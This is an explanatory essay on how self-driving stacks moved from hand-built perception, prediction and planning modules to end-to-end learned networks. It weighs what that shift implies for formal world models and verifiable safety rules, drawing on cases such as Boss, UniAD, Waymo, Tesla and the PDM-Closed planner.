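# What end-to-end driving replaced: perception, planners, world models and safety rules

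## The parts of a driving system and the three meanings of "world model"

A self-driving car is a car in which software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. Engineers call this software, from sensor readings to steering and pedal commands, the driving stack. For more than two decades, they built it as a chain of separate modules and wrote much of its decision-making by hand. Neural networks that learn from recorded driving have since taken over most of the chain. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) dates the shift to 2024 and 2025, when networks trained as a single system began to beat modular stacks on driving performance and passenger comfort.

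The change matters outside the car industry because some people treat it as a test case. One line of AI safety research aims to prove mathematically that an AI system will behave acceptably, and such a proof needs an explicit description of the world the system acts in. Driving systems once used many kinds of explicit description. If their engineers gave those up, perhaps nobody else should rely on them either. Whether that follows depends a good deal on which descriptions the engineers gave up and what they had used them for.

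### The classic stack

A cyclist riding up behind a delivery van parked in the bicycle lane will probably swing out into the traffic lane, where a self-driving car is approaching. Waymo (2019), the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, described almost the same case, in which one of its cars predicted that a rider would leave the bike lane to get around a parked trailer.

In the classic stack, the event passes through a fixed sequence of stages, which Nebot and Berrio Perez describe in turn. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with reflected laser light) record the street. A localisation module matches these readings against a detailed map to work out exactly where the car is, so the software can identify the strip of road under the van as a bicycle lane.

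Perception turns sensor readings into a continually updated list of objects with their positions and speeds, called the scene description. It might list a stationary van and a cyclist twenty metres behind it, moving at about five metres a second. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that in early systems, a programmer decided what to record about each object. A vehicle's entry might include its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Programmers therefore had to decide in advance whether to include a field for a cyclist's glance over the shoulder. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told the newsletter that in driving "there's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer".

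The prediction module estimates where each moving object will go over the next few seconds. Waymo (2020), a safety report for the general public, describes software that works out many possible paths for other road users and allows for the different ways cyclists, pedestrians and vehicles move. Here, the cyclist might brake behind the van or pull out into the car's lane. The planner, which chooses the car's own path and speed, has to pick an action that is acceptable in both cases, such as slowing down and leaving room. A hand-written rule about how much space to give a bicycle would belong to the planner. The control module then converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

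Calling all this "rule-based", as people often do, overstates the case, because each module could mix signal processing, computer vision and machine learning, as Nebot and Berrio Perez note. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes early modules that each did one small job, such as detecting pedestrians or telling when a light turned green. These were already models, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Engineers did decide by hand which modules existed and what each one passed to the next.

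That division made faults easier to trace. If the car passes too close to the cyclist, an engineer can read the logs to find out whether perception put the bicycle in the wrong place, prediction missed the swerve or the planner left too little room. But problems arise where the modules connect. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers may tune a perception module to detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning. A detector that misses a distant parked car can get the same score as one that misses the cyclist. The planner also works from a simplified and slightly delayed list, without access to anything the list leaves out. In addition, no team can write a rule for every unusual situation on the road, which the field calls the long-tail problem.

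### What "end-to-end" covers

End-to-end driving is an attempt to remove these joints, or at least to train across them. Guan and colleagues call a stack end-to-end when developers optimise the whole mapping, from inputs such as camera images and route commands to an action or a planned path, for the final driving task. Suppose a human driver in a recorded drive slowed and moved half a metre away from the van, while the network's output was to carry straight on. Training measures the difference and adjusts the network's weights to shrink it, working backwards from the output to the layers that process the raw image. The perception network therefore also learns from how its output affected the path, whereas in a modular stack it would have learned only from labels on vans and bicycles.

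The oldest end-to-end systems used a single network. ALVINN, which predates modern deep learning, mapped road images to steering commands, and NVIDIA's PilotNet later did the same after training on human driving. Such a network need not contain anything that an engineer could identify as a van or a cyclist. The same image of a junction can call for a left or a right turn, depending on where the passenger wants to go, so later researchers also gave the network a route command. A network that drifts from the human driver's path also reaches situations that are rare in the recordings, and its errors then compound.

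UniAD, a research system that Guan and colleagues treat as a turning point, still has recognisable components for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but its designers organised them all to improve the final plan.

Commercial systems span the same range. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced the entire stack with a single neural network and eliminated thousands of lines of rule-based code. Axios groups Wayve and Waabi with Tesla. Waymo defines a "pure" end-to-end system as one that turns raw pixels into steering commands, and rejects it as too opaque. Yet Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose training signals pass through every component. The model also produces explicit representations of objects and road layout, which help with safety checks while the car drives.

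Understanding AI reports that Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has pointed out that "end-to-end" describes a training strategy and doesn't specify an architecture. The article's author suspects that both sides exaggerate their differences. He found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram but couldn't find any details about it. So we can't tell from the label alone whether a car still keeps an explicit list that includes the cyclist.

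### Three things called a world model

*World Models* (2026), a broad survey, finds no universally accepted definition of "world model". In driving, the term has at least three meanings.

"World model" can mean the scene description. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a world model as a "digital construct of the vehicle's environment", which the software builds from sensor data for the planner to use. It covers the street at that moment, including any van or cyclist, and goes out of date within a fraction of a second. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving technology, builds two world models independently, one from cameras and one from radar and lidar, so that a failure in one need not disable the whole system. It filters each through Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), its mathematical rules for safe distances.

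"World model" can also mean a learned simulator, a trained network that generates how a scene would unfold. Waymo (2026) adapted its Waymo World Model from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's generator of interactive 3D environments. It produces synthetic camera and lidar data, and engineers control it with text prompts, altered road layouts or different driving inputs. They could take a recording of the van, add snow, bring the cyclist out a second later, and simulate the car overtaking instead of yielding. Waymo uses the simulator for training and testing, away from the road. Some research planners also use a learned predictive model to predict the results of candidate paths before choosing one. *World Models* proposes distinguishing these models, which forecast the result of an action, from generators that produce realistic sensor data and need not support any decision.

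A formal world model is a set of explicit mathematical statements about how the world behaves, used as the premise of a proof. The idea goes back to classical AI planning, which used symbolic world models that researchers wrote by hand, as *Business World Model* (2026) describes. In 1971, for example, Fikes and Nilsson encoded each action as an operator with preconditions and effects, and planning became a search through the resulting changes of state. In the van example, a formal model might include the assumptions that a cyclist moves sideways no faster than some limit and that the car can always brake at some minimum rate. It doesn't include a picture of the street or a prediction of whether this particular cyclist will pull out.

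Companies do not keep these meanings separate. Waymo calls its main driving network "a versatile, state-of-the-art world model", and that one network produces the scene description, proposes the car's path and underlies the simulator. The claim that driving has embraced world models therefore has no definite meaning unless the writer specifies which kind.

### Guaranteed safe AI

AI safety discussions concern the formal kind. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system. They grant that a car that drives a million miles without a human taking over probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may, for example, become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. The paper instead calls for a quantitative guarantee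 built from three parts.

The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines mathematically which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. If a full proof can't be obtained, the verifier may instead produce an upper bound on the probability of failure.

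In the van example, the model bounds how fast the cyclist can move and how hard the car can brake. The specification might require the car to stay at least a metre from the cyclist while the car is moving. The verifier must show that a proposed path keeps that distance for every cyclist movement the model allows. For a real vehicle, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" of rules ranked by priority, plus a smaller core specification that a backup system maintains when the car meets a situation its designers didn't model.

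Because the proof is "relative to the world model", the guarantee depends on how accurate that model is. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the verifier has proved the specification over *n* time steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A car that takes ten steps a second for an hour has *n* = 36,000. With ε at one in a million, the guaranteed probability for that hour is only about 96.5 per cent. With ε at one in a billion, it is about 99.996 per cent.

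The system being checked may be learned. Dalrymple and colleagues state that their approach doesn't depend on how the system was made, and the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret how it works. In their driving example, neural networks perceive, predict, plan and control, while monitors on the car check that the model's assumptions still hold. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a 2024 post, outlines a similar arrangement in which a layer of simple, provable code restricts the outputs of a learned driver that nobody has proved safe. A commenter on the post doubted that the layer could work, since it would either restrict the car so much that it drove badly or permit actions that nobody could prove safe.

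The world model can also come from learning. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. Level 0 is having no world model, and level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, which is presumably where a simulator like Waymo's would fall. At levels 2 and 3, machine learning may generate models of cause and effect, and at level 3 human experts audit them fully. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers can write an adequate model by hand where the environment is known or controllable, and they cite work on aircraft and self-driving cars. They expect that hand-building may fail for systems that deal directly with something like the world economy. In their driving example, they expect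 some components to be learned from data and others to be written by experts.

Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model for an untidy world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the proposal's authors, argues that the model must be sound but need not be exact. For example, a statement that a temperature will stay below 50 can be true without predicting the exact value. Likewise, a model can set limits on what the cyclist might do without predicting exactly what the cyclist will do. A sceptic commenting under the post called it "risible" to claim that sound approximations could be feasible without also being vacuous. Vacuity is a real danger, because a model in which the cyclist may appear anywhere at any speed is sound, but a verifier using it could approve almost nothing.

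### The bitter lesson and the disputed inference

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the general reason to expect hand-built models to fail. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Available computing power barely changes during a single research project, so researchers who want a quick improvement build in what they know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it do better. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale in this way without limit.

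Sutton argues that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term, but that in the long run its benefits plateau and it even inhibits progress. In chess, a computer using massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go some twenty years later, with important help from learning by self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed edges and features with deep networks that retain only convolution and certain invariances.

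One passage in Sutton applies closely to the classic stack, though he does not discuss cars. He tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or multiple agents, because their complexity is endless, and to build in only the methods that can discover them. A scene description is one of those simple ways. Understanding AI reports that Wayve and Tesla expect their simpler architectures to prevail for Sutton's reason. Even Waymo, which keeps more structure, now speaks of letting data "rather than brittle human priors" determine what is relevant.

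From there it is a short step to a conclusion about formal world models. The pieces of the argument have separate advocates. *The Bitter Lesson about Self-Driving Cars*, a newsletter essay, turns Sutton's lesson against driving's hand-built modules. A commenter in an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* takes Dalrymple's own plan to require a manually built world model about as predictive as the AI it is meant to check, and thinks this very likely unworkable even with vast amounts of AI labour. Put together, the inference runs:

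1. Developers of self-driving cars dropped hand-built parts for learned ones.
2. Formal world models are hand-built.
3. Therefore formal world models will lose to learned systems too.

The argument depends on Sutton's lesson to get from its premises to its conclusion. The lesson makes driving another instance of the pattern seen in chess, Go, speech and vision, rather than just one industry's experience, and makes formal world models look like the next candidate.

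## Perception and the explicit description of the scene

Developers replaced hand-built parts with learned ones more fully in perception than in any other part of the car, and they had largely done so before the end-to-end systems of 2024. They replaced the code that found objects in sensor data, but most kept some version of the object list that the code produced, which safety rules work from.

### Perception by hand

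In 2007 a team led by Carnegie Mellon University won the Urban Challenge, a race in city-style traffic organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The team's car, Boss, was a converted Chevrolet Tahoe. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) lists three outputs that Boss's perception software passed to the rest of the system: a map of static obstacles, a list of moving vehicles, and the car's location relative to the road.

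*Obstacle Detection and Tracking for the Urban Challenge* (Darms, Rybski and colleagues, 2009) describes the long chain of hand-written steps that produced the list of vehicles. Boss carried more than a dozen sensors, and none was good enough alone. Radar measured speed directly but did not measure an object's height, and it picked up manhole covers and metal road signs. A sloping road could produce much the same readings as the side of a car on a laser that scanned in a flat plane. The engineers therefore wrote a module for each type of sensor. The laser module searched for a straight edge, or for two edges meeting at nearly 90 degrees, which it assumed were the side or corner of a vehicle. The radar module extracted points, each with a speed.

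Many of these features were false, so the software filtered them. It rejected features too far from the mapped road, which removed bushes and roadside barriers, and used a map of nearby obstacles to identify places where the laser had only hit the ground. It accepted a radar point immediately if the point was clearly moving. It then used rules of thumb about angles and distances to match each remaining feature to an object already on the list.

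A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, then combined the evidence. For each object, the filter predicted the current position from the previous estimate and a simple model of motion, then corrected the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is larger when the engineers set the sensor noise lower relative to the prediction noise. If the filter predicts a car 30 metres ahead, the radar measures 31 metres and K is 0.3, the new estimate is 30.3 metres. Boss used an extended version of the filter and modelled each object as either a box of fixed length and width that moved like a steered vehicle, or a point. A voting scheme across the sensors chose between the two models.

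Each entry in the finished list held an object's shape, position, velocity and acceleration, with flags for whether it was moving and whether it had moved earlier. Darms and colleagues counted only cars as moving obstacles and did not classify what they tracked, so the system would presumably have treated the cyclist behind the van as a car. The list typically reached the planner about 150 milliseconds after the measurement. At its top speed of 48 kilometres an hour, Boss covered two metres in that time.

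Perception passed the planner a list partly because of how teams divided their work. *Caroline* (Rauskolb, Berger and colleagues, 2014) describes another finalist, a Volkswagen from the Technical University of Braunschweig. Its eight modules and predefined interfaces mirrored the division of work among several institutes. The team kept the flow of data linear so that each group could develop its module without disturbing the others. That is a good reason for an interface, but it has little to do with the information a planner needs.

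### How networks took over the work

Camera-based detection had its own hand-made features, such as histograms of oriented gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each patch of an image. *BirdNet* (2018), a lidar detection paper, describes a gradual move to learned features once convolutional networks and large image collections became available. *Deep learning for 3D Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Driving* (2023) puts the turning point in 2012.

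By Waymo's own account (Waymo, 2018), its engineers worked with the Google Brain research team to apply deep networks to pedestrian detection and cut the error rate a hundredfold within months. Waymo's *AutoML* (2019) describes a combination of neural networks that identified objects and tracked them over time. Boss had used edge matching and filters for this. Engineers still spent months tuning the structure of a network for each new task, but Waymo was starting to automate that work.

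Neural networks also replaced hand-designed sensor fusion, though companies disagreed about which sensors to keep. In 2021 Tesla dropped radar from new cars and relied on networks that estimated depth and velocity from camera images. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, reported higher precision and recall than with the earlier fusion system, meaning fewer false objects and fewer missed ones. InsideEVs quotes Elon Musk's argument for the change: "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" Boss's engineers had resolved such disagreements with noise settings and votes. Waymo kept cameras, lidar and radar, and now uses a network to combine their data.

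All this changed how the car filled in the list but left the list's format much as it had been on Boss. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) defines the detector's task as predicting the location, size and category of each nearby object, which prediction and planning then use.

### Training through the interface

A stack can have learned perception without being end-to-end, because a conventional object list prevents the planner's errors from being used to train the detector. Suppose the car passes too close to the cyclist because the detector placed the bicycle half a metre too far to the right. To correct the detector from this error, training must calculate how a small change in each of the detector's weights would have changed the path. Boss's matching step gives no useful result for this calculation, because an edge either matched a known object or did not, and a slight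 change in its angle usually had no effect on later steps.

End-to-end designers replace such steps with smooth operations. They also let the stages exchange learned features, or embeddings, which are long vectors of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. If a cyclist's glance over the shoulder helps to predict a swerve, the vector can carry some trace of it even if no programmer created a field for glances. Engineers can't read the vector directly, but designers can keep readable results alongside it. Guan and colleagues count even systems with occupancy maps and safety filters as end-to-end.

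### UniAD

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes UniAD, the clearest published example. UniAD has four perception and prediction modules followed by a planner. The modules communicate through queries, which are vectors that each represent one thing in the scene, such as a vehicle or a lane.

An encoder turns the images from several cameras into one grid of features, arranged as if seen from above. A module called TrackFormer finds road users in this grid. One set of queries detects objects that have just appeared. Once a cyclist is in view, a tracking query carries the vector representing the cyclist from frame to frame, until the cyclist has been gone for a certain time. One extra query represents the self-driving car itself. MapFormer similarly identifies lanes, dividers, crossings and the drivable area. Boss's team had taken this information from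 a supplied road file and a satellite image.

MotionFormer takes the queries for road users and road elements and forecasts several possible paths for all road users at once. The cyclist's forecast can therefore depend on the parked van, the edge of the lane and the approaching car. OccFormer then predicts which cells of the grid each road user will occupy at a series of future moments. The planner combines the car's own query with a command to turn left, turn right or keep forward, uses the feature grid again, and outputs a path.

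One more step, written by hand, adjusts that path while the system is running. It searches for the path τ that minimises

f(τ) = λ₁‖τ − τ̂‖² + λ₂ Σₜ D(τₜ, Ôₜ)

Here τ̂ is the network's path, Ôₜ is the predicted occupancy map at time t, and D grows as the path comes close to an occupied cell. The first term keeps the result near the network's path, the second pushes it away from where the cyclist will probably be, and the two λs set the balance between them. This step could not work on unreadable vectors, because computing D requires the locations of occupied cells.

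Hu and colleagues trained the tracking and mapping modules for six passes through the data, then all the modules together for twenty. Labels for objects, lanes and future positions supervised the intermediate modules throughout, so human categories still shaped what the network learned. Some hand-written physics also remained in training, in a step that smoothed the recorded paths MotionFormer learned from by penalising unrealistic curvature and acceleration.

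On recorded drives, the full UniAD system's planned paths had a collision rate of 0.43 per cent, against 0.77 per cent for a planner trained without the intermediate tasks. The scene description in UniAD was learned, and producing it seems to have helped the planner. But the planner no longer depended on the readable version. Hu and colleagues report cases in which tracking missed an object or got its heading badly wrong and the planned path was still reasonable. They present this as a strength, which it is for driving, but it also means that the path can disagree with the scene description someone might use to check it.

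### Waymo's foundation model

Waymo's design, published in December 2025, runs on public roads and deliberately keeps the explicit description. It begins with two encoders. The Sensor Fusion Encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces objects, their semantic attributes and embeddings. The Driving VLM is a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. Waymo trained it using its sister company's Gemini model to handle rare scenes that call for wider knowledge. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead. The lanes may be physically clear, so a list of positions might not reveal any problem with driving past, but the VLM can signal that the car should take another route or turn around. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial judgement to drive on their own.

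Both encoders feed a World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map, generates the car's path and outputs signals for checking that path. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller model with a matching structure to imitate it.

Embeddings link the components, but the model also outputs objects and road layout explicitly. A separate validation layer uses these explicit outputs for safety checks on the road. Waymo also uses them to run simulations efficiently and to score behaviour during training.

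In Waymo's system, the scene description is learned and is no longer the only source of information about other vehicles. Boss's planner got that information only from the object list. Waymo's decoder receives both the objects and the embeddings, and the company gives no figures for how much the path depends on each. The listed reasons for keeping the objects mostly concern checking, simulation and scoring rather than driving itself.

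A driving system with separate blocks can still produce output that people cannot read. Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* describes a design from the supplier Bosch in which the interfaces between the perception, fusion and planning blocks adapt as the blocks train together. When an audience member asked Bosch Mobility's technology chief how interpretable those interfaces were, Yoshida heard no good answer. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, told her that such systems need a middle layer that people can "wiretap". Waymo's explicit descriptions of objects come close to such a layer.

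### Tesla's case against the interface

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, thinks separating perception from planning was a mistake, however well a company computes the information passed between them. In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) calls the interface "very ill-defined" and says it can lose critical information. Tesla's network takes in camera video and other inputs and produces the next action, with no explicit perception of vehicles or road boundaries in between.

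A list like Boss's had a precise format, but it was "ill-defined" in that nobody managed to define which fields would be enough. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) shows a car waiting for some chickens to cross a road, including one straggler, and another car backing up and going around geese that were standing still. The difference was in how the birds moved their legs. He suggests that a modular stack would have needed "a chicken leg detector" and then a way to pass its result to the planner.

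Uncertainty causes similar trouble. A planner should treat a possible cyclist differently from a definite one, so each stage has to pass a measure of its uncertainty to the next. In his June 2026 talk, also called *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy grants that engineers can technically attach probabilities to everything, but doesn't think it works very well in practice. He also prefers a single network because its computing time is predictable, which matters when the car must act many times a second.

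The argument about lost information is a good reason not to make the list a planner's only input. UniAD and Waymo's model already avoid this by passing learned vectors between stages. But the argument is no reason to stop producing a list as well, and Tesla still produces one. Elluswamy says engineers can prompt the same network for three-dimensional occupancy, other objects, traffic lights, signs and road boundaries, and can ask it in plain language why it made a decision. Answering a question in February 2026, he added vehicles' three-dimensional locations, shapes and predicted movements. In his June talk, he again included vehicle detection, traffic lights and road boundaries among the outputs, as aids to debugging.

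These outputs help with training too. Elluswamy estimates that thirty seconds of input contains roughly two billion tokens, the units of data that a network processes. From these, the network must produce just two tokens, for steering and acceleration. With so much input, it could easily learn to brake in response to shaking tree branches. Training it to locate vehicles as well helps it connect the right pixels with the right actions.

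On the road, however, Elluswamy regards only the control actions as essential and everything else as auxiliary. He says developers can attach the readable outputs during training and detach them when the car drives, or use them only for debugging. He does not say which of them a car computes in ordinary traffic. Tesla therefore now uses the scene description as a training aid and a diagnostic tool, rather than as the planner's input. Elluswamy also claims that the outputs offer some guarantee of safety. They can show engineers what the network failed to understand, but that does not by itself stop a bad action while the car is moving.

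### What a distance rule needs

A simple rule for following another vehicle is to stay far enough back to stop in time if it brakes hard. Suppose both vehicles brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the car behind is travelling at 20 metres per second and takes one second to react. It covers 20 metres before it starts braking and another 40 while braking, 60 in all. If the vehicle in front is also travelling at 20 metres per second, it needs 40 metres to stop, so the gap must be at least 20 metres. If it is travelling at 10 metres per second, it stops in 10 metres, so the gap must be at least 50. A 30-metre gap therefore satisfies the rule in the first case but is 20 metres too short in the second.

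So the rule needs fairly accurate values for the position and speed of the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle is travelling at 16 metres a second but perception reports 20, the rule will accept the 30-metre gap, although the true requirement is 34.4 metres. The rule also needs the lane, to establish which vehicle is "ahead". Boss's distance-keeping code filtered the object list by lane, partly to avoid braking for parked cars, then selected the nearest vehicle and matched its speed.

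A network that outputs only steering and acceleration provides no explicit description of the scene. A checker could detect that the car is about to brake gently, but could not determine whether gentle braking is enough. With UniAD, it could take positions from the tracking module and calculate speeds from how they change over time. Waymo's model outputs objects and road elements partly to support such checks. To check Tesla's model this way, engineers would have to keep its detachable outputs running whenever the car drives, or build a second perception system.

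Those two options give different protection. An extra output from the driving network is easy to add, but it relies on the same cameras and largely the same features as the action it is meant to check. If those features don't capture a dark lorry at night, the network may steer towards it while the list shows an empty lane, and the rule will allow the manoeuvre. Separate perception with different sensors, like the two independent scene descriptions that Mobileye builds, makes it less likely that both will miss the same object. However, it requires maintaining much of the explicit perception that Elluswamy was glad to leave behind.

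## Prediction and planning code, and how it fares in tests

Hand-written planning code stayed in cars for years after networks had taken over perception. At Tesla, for example, networks found vehicles and lanes in camera images while C++ code decided what to do about them. Tesla says it has since removed that code from its product, and at least one other company had done much the same on its test cars earlier. Researchers who ran learned and hand-written planners on the same scenarios got mixed results on which drove better, and many of the best scores came from combining the two.

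### What companies removed

In August 2023 Elon Musk streamed a drive through Palo Alto in a Model S running a test build of version 12 of Tesla's software. As Kothari reported in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (2023), Musk said that version 11 contained "over 300,000 lines of C++" and version 12 "basically none of that". Version 11 had explicit code for roundabouts, for example, but Musk said version 12 had no lines of code for slowing down for speed bumps, giving cyclists room or stopping at stop signs. The network had learned to do these things from video of people driving.

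People don't always drive as the law requires, though. Ashok Elluswamy, who was also in the car, said that only 0.5 per cent of drivers come to a complete halt at stop signs. According to Musk, regulators insisted that the car stop completely, so Tesla specially trained the network to do what a programmer would once have written as a rule. During the drive, the car still rolled over the line at one stop sign, and Musk had to intervene when it almost ran a red light.

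Version 12 reached customers in 2024, but at first its network controlled the car only in cities, while hand-written heuristics still controlled it on highways. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* that the network replaced those heuristics at the end of September 2024.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. The line count comes from Musk, and "basically none" could still mean some code, whose size and purpose only Tesla knows. Nebot and Berrio Perez rely on unnamed reports for part of their account of version 14's architecture. Guan and colleagues left proprietary systems out of their survey when there was too little technical detail to compare them.

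Outsiders also can't tell how much better the network drives than the code did. Hetzner notes that Tesla has never released its internal results. Data from volunteers showed 724 highway miles between critical interventions on version 13.2, up from 85 on builds of version 12.5. But some of those earlier builds still used the heuristics on highways, and the improvement looks much smaller if the count starts after the switch to the network. The network may have been far better on highways than the code it replaced, but the newest software also ran only on cars with newer computers, so the two groups of cars differed in more than their planners.

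Tesla's published collision figures compare supervised use of the software with ordinary human driving, so they don't measure the same thing as tests of the planning code. Nebot and Berrio Perez point out that the software's advantage shrinks from about seven times to 1.7 times when the software is compared with manually driven Teslas that have modern safety features.

An earlier case is better documented. In 2021 Woven Planet, now Woven by Toyota, made a learned planner the default on its test cars in San Francisco and Palo Alto. *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* (Niendorf and Agon, 2021) describes a single network that received a description of the scene from the perception stack and a map, and produced a full trajectory, including positions, speeds, accelerations and steering commands. When early versions turned badly and left the road, the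 engineers guessed that the training data contained too few turns. After they added more, the car stayed in its lane.

Woven replaced its hand-written planner with a network but kept a conventional scene description, so its car was not end-to-end in the sense of training everything from raw images. It also kept a light layer of rules behind the network, for instance to guarantee a minimum distance from a red light. Niendorf and Agon report no comparison with the old planner, but they say the company made the change because hand-crafted rules might be limiting the speed and scale of development. That reason concerns engineering effort, and it could be true even if the old code drove just as well.

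### What a hand-written planner does

Planning code typically combines rules for particular situations, a search through possible paths, and a numerical cost for comparing those paths. A rule can be as simple as braking when an object is straight ahead. The search and the costs are harder to explain, and a recent study of classic methods describes them clearly.

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) follows the textbook division of planning into two steps. A path source determines where to drive, and a trajectory method then determines how fast to go along that path and how far to depart from it.

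The delivery van in the earlier bicycle-lane example might also stick out into the traffic lane. The A* algorithm divides the road into half-metre squares, blocks those too close to the van, and finds the route through the rest with the lowest total penalty. The route may include corners that no car could turn. Hybrid A* avoids this by searching over headings as well as positions, joining short arcs that the car can drive and checking the car's whole outline against obstacles. RRT* grows a tree of random points outwards from the car and keeps improving the branches. The simplest path source follows the lane and leaves the trajectory method to deal with the van.

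The cyclist moves, so the trajectory method has to consider time. One approach draws a graph of distance along the path against time. If the forecast puts the cyclist in the car's lane, 25 to 30 metres ahead, between the third and sixth seconds, the planner blocks that rectangle of the graph. It then searches for the lowest-penalty speed profile that avoids the rectangle, so the car either gets past before the third second or stays back until the sixth. Other methods generate many candidate trajectories and pick the one with the lowest penalty, or start from several rough guesses and adjust the steering and acceleration until the penalty stops falling. The penalty typically depends on comfort, speed, distance from the path and closeness to other road users. Engineers set the weight of each factor by hand or by automated search.

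PDM-Closed has become the standard hand-written planner in research. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built it on the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following traffic that was already more than twenty years old:

dv/dt = a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the safety margin. The constants a, which limits acceleration, and δ are also chosen by hand. Suppose the car is doing 10 metres per second with a target of 15, a is 1, δ is 4 and s\* is 15 metres. The formula gives an acceleration of about 0.55 metres per second squared if the gap is 30 metres, and braking at about 1.4 metres per second squared if it is 10 metres.

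A single target speed made the car either too aggressive or too slow, depending on the scene. PDM-Closed therefore runs the formula at five target speeds, from 20 to 100 per cent of the speed limit. It does this along the centre of the lane and along lines one metre to either side, which gives fifteen proposals. The planner simulates how the car would follow each one over the next four seconds and scores the results. If even the best proposal would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

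*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as a weighted sum of terms for time to collision, direction, speed limit, progress and comfort, multiplied by three factors for collisions, leaving the drivable area and failing to make progress. If any factor is zero, the whole score is zero, so a comfortable trajectory can't make up for a crash.

PDM-Closed also needs to predict what everyone else will do, and it does this crudely, by assuming that every road user will keep going at the same speed in the same direction. It therefore predicts that the cyclist behind the van will ride straight into the back of it. The forecast changes only once the cyclist has begun to swerve.

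### Results with perfect perception

Dauner and colleagues tested PDM-Closed on nuPlan, a simulator that starts each fifteen-second scenario from recorded traffic. It gives every planner a detailed map and the true position and speed of every object, so it tests planning alone. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the planner's output and the scene changes accordingly. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements (non-reactive) or respond to the car using the Intelligent Driver Model (reactive). The planner scores between 0 and 100 on each scenario, and most at-fault collisions reduce the score to zero.

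Much earlier research used open-loop tests, which compare a planner's output with what the human driver did in the recording. Dauner and colleagues found that on nuPlan, planners with better open-loop scores tended to have worse closed-loop scores. They trained a small network that received only the centre line of the route and the car's recent motion. It achieved the best open-loop score of any planner they tested, 86, without any information about other vehicles, so a high open-loop score is little evidence that a planner can avoid a cyclist. In closed loop the network scored only 50 to 54, because small errors built up until the car left the road.

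In closed-loop tests with reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scored 92, the plain Intelligent Driver Model scored 77, and PlanCNN, the best learned planner in the comparison, scored 72. A version of PDM-Closed that added a learned component for long-range forecasts, without changing the driving itself, won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. The other leading entries also combined a learned forecast with rule-based processing.

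PDM-Closed's scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's own metric, which weakens the result. Look's planners use their own cost functions, and the best of them scored 90.0 with non-reactive traffic on the same 1,118 scenarios (Val14), about three points below PDM-Closed. Copying the metric may therefore have helped a little, but it can't explain most of the lead that hand-written planners had in 2023.

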